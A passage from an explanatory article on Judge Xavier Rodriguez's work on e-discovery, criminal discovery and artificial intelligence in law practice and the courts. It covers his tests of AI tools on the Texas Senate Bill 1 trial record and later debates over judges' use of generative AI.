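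Lawyers next remove privileged material, chiefly confidential legal advice, and list it in a log so that the other side can challenge their privilege claims. A judge can settle a challenge by reading the documents privately. Rodriguez ruled on a less common kind of privilege when he ordered Texas legislators to hand over documents about Senate Bill 1, an order the Fifth Circuit later reversed. Lawyers can also disclose too much by mistake. In 2022 a lawyer for the broadcaster Alex Jones accidentally sent the contents of Jones's phone to lawyers for two parents who were suing Jones, and did not act in time to get them back. Rodriguez published an article on that lawsuit in January 2023.

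Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. The rule does not define a reasonable inquiry, but a judge must sanction a violation that lacks substantial justification. Rodriguez wrote about the rule in a 2022 article for the State Bar litigators' magazine, "My Responses to these Discovery Requests were Reasonable, Right?" In their 2018 article, he and Horan wrote that lawyers may rely on what clients tell them only where the circumstances make that appropriate, and urged lawyers to consider whether they had left too much of the search to the client.

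### Investigating the other side's search

A party who suspects that documents are missing may find it hard to prove, because the evidence is usually on the other side's computers. "Meta-discovery", or discovery about discovery, means investigating how an opponent searched for documents. Rodriguez and Horan wrote about it in response to *In re Shipman*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 2018.

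Jamie Shelton sued her former business partner, Marion Shipman, and wanted his financial records. Shipman testified that he had produced everything he had and that an old computer had crashed in 2012. A few days later he reported that his son had helped him find files from that computer in a backup folder, and his lawyer handed them over. The trial judge then ordered Shipman to give an examiner every computer and storage device he had used since January 2000. The Supreme Court of Texas overturned the order. It held that late documents and vague testimony create only suspicion. Under its 2009 decision in *In re Weekley Homes*, a party who wants an opponent's computers examined for deleted files must also show that the way the opponent stores data will allow an examiner to recover them.

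Rodriguez and Horan argued that such a high standard "may only encourage discovery abuse." Their objection is persuasive, since a party can rarely describe an opponent's storage system before getting discovery about it. They also rejected the view of some federal judges that only bad faith justifies meta-discovery. They reasoned that bad faith matters when a judge is deciding on punishment, but an order to compel is meant to get a full answer.

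They proposed that judges require good cause, which a party could usually show by pointing to a "material deficiency" in what the other side had produced. The party would need some specific sign that other documents exist or once existed. The judge would then weigh the likely benefit of an investigation against its cost, considering what is at stake and which side has access to the information. A cheaper first step would be to have someone who knows the facts swear that nothing remains and, where this would not expose the lawyers' strategy, explain how the search was done. Examining the computers would be reserved for "appropriate cases".

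The best reply to the proposal is in *Shipman* itself. A person who finds a forgotten folder and hands it over shows that the earlier production was incomplete. If that exposes all of his computers to inspection, the next person to find such a folder has what the court called a "perverse incentive" to keep quiet. Large productions also nearly always miss something. In a California case that Rodriguez and Horan discuss, the complaining party could point to two missing emails among thousands of documents. Much therefore depends on how judges interpret "material".

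The proposal does limit the damage, since the order against Shipman, which was broader than even Shelton had requested, would probably have failed the two judges' cost test as well. The judges and the Texas court also disagree less than it seems, because the court expected Shelton to question Shipman closely about his computer skills and how he had searched. Rodriguez and Horan objected to making a requesting party pay for more rounds of questions when it is already plain that the other side has held something back.

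### The Sedona Conference

*Meta-Discovery* appeared in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit research and education institute whose judges, lawyers and technical experts publish guidance on e-discovery and related law. Each of its working groups covers one subject. A small team drafts a paper, the wider group comments, and the institute usually invites public comments before it issues a final version. For example, Working Group 1, which covers electronic document retention and production, produced *The Sedona Principles, Third Edition*, which names its drafting team. The guidance is not binding, but judges often cite it.

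In its 2008 Cooperation Proclamation, the institute asked lawyers to cooperate in discovery by telling each other where relevant data is and trying to agree on how to search it, and to save their adversarial efforts for the facts and the law. It argued that this is consistent with a lawyer's duty to the client, who otherwise pays for the disputes. But a lawyer who volunteers information may get nothing in return. The *Sedona Principles* also let each party choose its own search methods, on the ground that it knows its own data best, and a lawyer can cite that as a reason to explain very little. Rodriguez and Horan also noticed that two Sedona publications seemed to set different standards for when meta-discovery is justified.

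Cooperation is therefore more likely when judges insist on it. The institute publishes a companion volume for judges, *Resources for the Judiciary*, with suggestions for managing discovery at each stage of a case. Rodriguez reviewed the third edition (June 2020) and wrote parts of it. He joined the institute's Judicial Advisory Board in 2018. According to his biography at the Western District of Texas, he has also advised Georgetown University's e-discovery institute since 2019 and EDRM, an organization known for its diagram of the steps of e-discovery, since 2020.

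### Teaching and the Duke thesis

Rodriguez was a lecturer at the University of Texas at San Antonio from 2006 to 2009 and has been an adjunct professor at St. Mary's University School of Law, also in San Antonio, since 2009. He teaches e-discovery, federal courts, employment law (which he used to practice) and artificial intelligence. The AI course is the newest, since a version of his faculty page from before he finished his Duke degree in 2023 lists only the other three. He has also given more than 450 talks, many of them in the continuing education that lawyers need to keep their licenses.

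By mid-2021, while still hearing cases, Rodriguez had enrolled in Duke University's Master of Laws in Judicial Studies, a degree for judges, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Bar Foundation Gives Judge Xavier Rodriguez Statewide Recognition*. The program consists of two four-week summer sessions and an original-research thesis worth six of the 24 credits, according to Duke Law's *Judicial Studies LLM*. He graduated in 2023, the year the Sedona journal published his article on AI and the practice of law.

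His thesis was about criminal cases, where the usual complaint is the reverse of Shelton's: defense lawyers often say that prosecutors give them too much material, in no useful order. *Unable to Bear the Weight of the 'Document Dump'*, by the president of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, describes hard drives that hold millions of pages. The problem now extends beyond corporate fraud. *Managing Digital Discovery* reports that large volumes of digital evidence are increasingly common in ordinary prosecutions, partly because phones and household devices record so much. A defendant may be in jail while a court-appointed lawyer reviews the evidence.

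Rule 16.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect in December 2019. It requires the prosecution and defense to confer within 14 days of the arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges, and to try to agree on a timetable and procedures. Lowenstein Sandler's *New Rule of Criminal Procedure Can and Should Be Used* explains that either side may then ask the judge to step in. The rule does not require prosecutors to supply an index or use a searchable format. Rodriguez argued that it is insufficient for the amount of data the government now collects and proposed an additional Rule 16.2.

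Prosecutors have a serious objection to stricter requirements. The U.S. Department of Justice has pointed out that one incident can produce dozens of videos from several agencies and that organizing them is an enormous job. An index that singled out the important files could also reveal the prosecution's strategy. But prosecutors need to organize the evidence for their own use, and a judge could require basic labels, such as the source and date of each file, without asking which ones they consider important.

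It is also difficult to decide which cases a special rule should cover. Before Rule 16.1, the committee that drafts the criminal rules asked lawyers whether the trouble came from electronic files, volume or complexity, according to U.S. Courts papers. A rule for every case would burden simple prosecutions, but limiting it to "complex" ones would lead to arguments about which cases qualify.

The committee has since turned to another proposal for widening criminal discovery. Reuters' *A Fair Fight* reported that defense lawyers want permission to question up to five witnesses under oath before trial, with a judge's approval. The committee was considering the idea at its November 2025 meeting, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Committee to Weigh Permitting Depositions in Criminal Cases*.

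## Writing on artificial intelligence in law practice and the courts

Rodriguez began writing on artificial intelligence in May 2021 with *Judging A Book*, a review for the legal news service Law360 of *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner* by Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge in New York. Forrest wrote about software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, which some judges consult when they set bail or pass sentence. She argued that using these tools sacrifices fairness to the individual for the greatest overall benefit, and that they are unsuited to criminal justice in their current form. When Rodriguez wrote about the same tools two years later, he was willing to let courts use them, but only for advice.

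### The 2023 article

He took that position in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Practice of Law* (2023), a guide for practicing lawyers that the Sedona Conference released ten months after ChatGPT appeared. He left copyright, liability for harm that AI causes and other broad policy questions to legislators, agencies and later court cases. A version for Texas lawyers, *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law in Texas*, came out in a Texas law review that fall, and the magazine *San Antonio Lawyer* reprinted it in 2024.

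He thanked e-discovery specialists for their help, including Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, and Ron Hedges, a retired federal magistrate judge. He also thanked Jackie Schafer, the founder of Clearbrief, a legal-writing program that he mentioned in the article and later tested. He wrote that he was not endorsing any product.

His main advice was that lawyers are responsible for everything they file, whatever tool produced it. A language model writes by predicting likely words, so it can cite a convincing case that does not exist. Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, had filed a brief from ChatGPT citing six such cases, and the judge sanctioned them. Rodriguez told lawyers to check the facts, the authorities and the quality of the argument.

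Lawyers must also protect client data. A free chatbot may store what a lawyer types and use it for training, while the terms of a paid service may forbid this. Some court orders require lawyers to certify at the end of a case that they have destroyed the other side's documents. A lawyer who has uploaded those documents to an AI service cannot truthfully certify this unless the provider has agreed to delete them. Rodriguez still thought a total ban on AI at a law firm would be "largely unworkable."

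Rodriguez expected price to be a temporary obstacle. In August 2023, the largest GPT-4 model cost $0.06 per 1,000 input tokens, or about 750 words, so having it read a 750,000-word case file once cost about $60. Output tokens cost twice as much, and each new question could mean paying for the file again. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens, which lowered the price of the same reading to about $1.25.

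### Disclosure orders

After *Mata*, some judges issued standing orders about AI in court filings. Meyer (2023) reported in *‘Prone to hallucinations and bias’* that Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, was among the first. GovTech's *Texas Judicial Branch Issues AI Overview* describes a Texas order of this kind that required lawyers to attest either that they had not used generative AI or that they had checked its output by traditional means.

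Rodriguez thought such orders were probably unnecessary. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law and the facts support it. He also warned that a loosely worded order could require lawyers to disclose that they had used Westlaw or Lexis, the standard legal research services, or the grammar checker Grammarly. He thought any order should state only that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Berman agreed in *A Review of Sedona’s “Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Practice of Law”* (2023), writing that disclosure orders had always bothered him.

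One argument for the orders is that Rule 11 already bound the lawyers in *Mata*, and they filed the invented cases anyway. An order warns lawyers of the specific danger just before they file, and a lawyer who has signed a false certificate can hardly claim not to have known about it. An order limited to AI that drafts text would also answer part of Rodriguez's objection, because it need not cover spelling checkers. But the research services have since built generative AI into their ordinary products, and if nearly every lawyer has to disclose using it, judges learn very little from the disclosure. A certificate that a person has read every cited case would be more useful, and it is close to the order Rodriguez was prepared to accept. Neither side offered figures on whether disclosure orders reduce the number of false citations.

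Rodriguez was more worried about people who represent themselves. He predicted that chatbots would give them "unmerited confidence" in weak cases and that courts might be unprepared for the extra filings. Judge Nichole Patton of Cook County, Illinois, has since told Law360 that "we're getting inundated with this paperwork" and that colleagues without law clerks struggle to check it (*How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*).

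MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) describes a Reddit post that told immigration applicants how to sue over delays in their cases. The post advised them to draft the papers with Microsoft's Copilot and pay a lawyer $150 to polish them. Some of those applicants may have had good claims that they could not otherwise have afforded to bring, so more filings do not necessarily mean more bad ones. Rodriguez has also written that AI could make justice more accessible to people without lawyers.

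### Secret algorithms and AI evidence

Many algorithms are trade secrets, which causes trouble when a court or public agency relies on one. Rodriguez compared two cases. One was *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin judge consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, before imposing the maximum sentence. The defendant could not find out how the program calculated his score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that this did not violate due process, because other factors supported the sentence and the score had not been decisive.

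In the second case, a Houston school district rated its teachers with a secret formula. In 2017 a federal court in Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' request for an injunction, because they could not check the accuracy of their scores without the algorithm and its data. Rodriguez called this "the better approach", since courts must weigh a company's secrets against the risk of wrongly depriving someone of liberty or property.

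The two rulings conflict less than he suggested, because the Wisconsin court was reviewing a sentence that rested on several factors, while the Houston court decided only that the teachers' claim could proceed. His preference is still persuasive, because a judge may not know how much a number influenced a sentence but can usually establish whether the person affected could check the number. He and Horan had reasoned similarly about an opponent's search in discovery.

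Rodriguez wanted courts to treat AI advice on bail and sentencing as a "nonbinding recommendation" and to ask how the developers chose the factors and dealt with bias. Some earlier programs had used a defendant's home address, which can stand in for race where neighborhoods are segregated. But in a study he cited, people with no bias of their own tended to follow a biased model's advice on what to do, while they kept to their own judgment when the model only described the situation. A recommendation is also advice on what to do, so making it nonbinding may not protect a defendant much.

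Rodriguez thought the existing rules might be flexible enough to handle AI evidence at trial. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires technical evidence to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision (1993), judges consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Rodriguez urged judges to leave time for a hearing on these points, because they are hard to settle for AI. Developers may be unable to explain how a neural network reached its answer, though they may be able to show how often its answers are correct. A later version of the model may also perform differently from the one they tested.

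Rodriguez called deepfakes, convincing AI alterations of audio or video, an immediate concern. A party can offer a fake as real or claim that a real recording is fake, and both sides may then need expensive experts.

Federal rulemakers have since considered going further than he thought necessary. In August 2025 they published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. Without such a rule, a party might avoid the usual scrutiny of an expert's methods by presenting only the software's output. The proposal does not cover deepfakes.

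### Testing AI on the voting-law trial

Rodriguez tested AI on the record of the trial over Texas's Senate Bill 1, which had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He reported the results in the Duke journal *Judicature* in *Judging AI* (2025), an article to which his career law clerk, Caroline Bell, contributed.

The federal courts' filing system searches by keyword, cannot search the text of many scanned documents, and does not let a judge limit a search to selected documents. Merlin, an e-discovery company, agreed to help Rodriguez's chambers find exhibits. After the court's IT staff checked Merlin's security, the chambers uploaded about a thousand documents to a private site. Merlin's software made the scans searchable, and the chambers staff could find key exhibits and testimony without writing complicated searches. Rodriguez was pleased and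 reported no errors, but he did not measure how much relevant material the searches missed, which an elusion test would have estimated.

Merlin also uses retrieval-augmented generation to summarize testimony. The software finds the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer with links to the record. This reduces hallucination because the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. Rodriguez asked it to describe curbside voting, in which election workers bring a ballot to a voter's car. It answered within seconds, drawing on testimony from several witnesses. An intern did a narrower version of the task, using one witness's testimony from one day. The usual estimate is that an experienced lawyer summarizes about 25 pages an hour, and Rodriguez's clerks and interns were much slower.

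Rodriguez found the intern's summary more focused and better suited to direct use in an opinion. He used Merlin's as a starting point for finding evidence. He printed the two texts together but did not discuss another difference between them. The intern recorded that curbside voting could take 45 minutes, while Merlin's answer omitted how long voters waited, even though the software could draw on the whole record. The answer did include testimony that the method was secure and available at every polling place. A judge in a voting-rights case would want to know about the wait, and the links cannot reveal this kind of error because they lead only to evidence that the software included.

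Rodriguez tested Merlin's ability to draft an opinion by asking it for findings of fact and conclusions of law on whether the vote-harvesting ban violated the First Amendment. He had already published his own decision on the ban, and he left it out of the uploaded material. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Merlin produced 1,685 summaries of the documents and then wrote a 12-page draft based on them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The draft discussed other parts of S.B. 1 and parties who had already left the case, and it did not explain which plaintiffs had the right to challenge the ban.

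Merlin chose the same legal test that Rodriguez had, strict scrutiny, but he suspected that it did so because the plaintiffs, who favored that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants. Merlin had no database of legal authorities to check the briefs against.

For his second attempt, he asked only for findings of fact, named the parties and listed the topics to cover. The resulting ten pages were "impressive." They included specific and accurate examples, such as a teachers' union that had replaced much of its canvassing with texts and phone calls. They also cited a state official, Jonathan White, who said he would need to research whether a meal or a gift bag counted as illegal payment.

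But the second prompt asked for examples of witnesses' "difficulties and confusion" and for findings "showing how" the ban had limited the plaintiffs' speech. It did not ask for evidence on the other side. Rodriguez acknowledged that he had to build some judgments into the prompt. The test therefore showed that the software could collect support for a conclusion a judge had already reached, which is easier than weighing conflicting evidence. A judge who used such a prompt before deciding might mistake the one-sided answer for a full account of the evidence.

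Rodriguez used Clearbrief, which works inside Microsoft Word and scores how well a cited source supports each sentence. His chambers used it to check the parties' briefs and record citations, prepare timelines for hearings and review his drafts before publication. He found it better than Merlin for everyday work because Merlin needs a separate site for each case. He did not say how many mistakes Clearbrief caught or missed.

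Rodriguez concluded that AI was "not yet ready to replace judges" but could take over much of the work of finding and describing evidence. In 2023 he had advised judges to be cautious about using generative AI in decisions and opinions. He had also written that a judge who relied solely on AI without checking it would arguably violate the Texas code of judicial conduct. He held to both points in 2025 and wrote that he did not use AI to draft orders. But he now thought much of the profession's alarm was "misplaced."

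He also argued that judges, rather than court administrators, should decide how far to trust AI. He found it odd to trust judges with life-or-death decisions but doubt their judgment about software. A careless judge, he reasoned, risks embarrassment and reversal, and could just as easily copy the winning side's brief. The comparison with a brief is incomplete because the losing side has read the brief and can point out its mistakes, while nobody outside the chambers sees an AI draft or summary. Reversal is also a weak safeguard against factual errors, since appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact.

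### Judges' use of AI since 2025

In February 2025 Rodriguez and five co-authors, including Dixon and Goddard, published *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines for judges. They wrote that "judges remain solely responsible for their decisions" (quoted in Reed Smith's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*). They accepted uses such as rough transcripts, preliminary translations and help for people without lawyers, according to Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025). They also warned that no known tool had fully solved hallucination and that a person must verify all output.

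Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued orders in 2025 that contained false quotations and other errors, and withdrew them after lawyers complained. The judges blamed an intern and a clerk who had used AI, according to *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026). Neals then banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers. A Georgia appeals court also overturned a divorce order that relied on invented cases, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

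These mistakes support Rodriguez's rule that someone must check AI output, but they weaken his case for leaving the matter to each judge, because the judges responsible for the orders did not catch the errors. A clerk's access to AI matters as much as the judge's own habits.

Rodriguez's experiments with AI drew criticism from the Fifth Circuit in February 2026, when it reversed his decision on the vote-harvesting ban. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (2026), Judge Edith Jones called his reasoning "shoddy hypothetical analysis" and added a footnote about a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which he had discussed using AI on a Texas election case. She wrote that it was "uncertain" whether this was the same case, but that the public must not think judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools." David Horrigan, who writes on e-discovery law, objected that the interview showed Rodriguez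 using AI responsibly, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026).

*Judging AI* had largely answered Jones's question the year before. Rodriguez did use Merlin in the same litigation, but he asked it for draft findings only after he had issued his own. Even before he ruled, Bloomberg Law's *Law Clerk vs. AI* had reported that only the human work would enter the court record. The reversal rested on legal grounds, such as Jones's holding that White's need to do research did not make the ban unconstitutionally vague. Still, Jones had a fair point about public confidence, because the parties cannot tell from an opinion what part AI played in preparing it.

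By April 2026 Rodriguez had gone further in his use of AI. He told Wu that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the outcome. He also uses it to prepare timelines, suggest questions for lawyers and search the evidence in age discrimination cases for discriminatory remarks. Law360 reported that he uses no AI for "adjudicative tasks", which is consistent with what he told Wu only if drafting a ruling is not an adjudicative task.

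That is debatable. Law clerks have long drafted rulings for judges, and a judge who knows the field is well placed to notice a mistake. But writing out the reasons can reveal that a decision does not hold up, and AI will readily supply plausible reasons for any result it is given. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made a broader objection to Wu, that judges "can't gamble" with a technology known to hallucinate. A 2024 Stanford study found errors in 17 to 33 percent of answers from leading legal research tools, although the companies say their tools have improved considerably since.

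Rodriguez co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI use among federal judges. It was sent to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. More than 60 percent of respondents had used AI in their work, but only 22 percent used it weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose. About 20 percent formally banned AI in their chambers, and 24 percent had no official policy. The random selection is a strength, but nearly four in five judges did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or comfortable discussing it.

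The federal courts' administrative office circulated interim guidance on AI in July 2025. It permits experiments with AI, warns against delegating core judicial functions to it and encourages each court to write its own policy. Rodriguez therefore slightly overstated the lack of standards when he told Law360 in 2026, "There are no standards right now," and described the 94 federal districts as having "basically 94 independent IT departments." In January 2026 he helped found the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium, where judges exchange advice without vendors present. It soon had 325 members. He is also working on an AI tool for the Western District that other federal courts could adopt.
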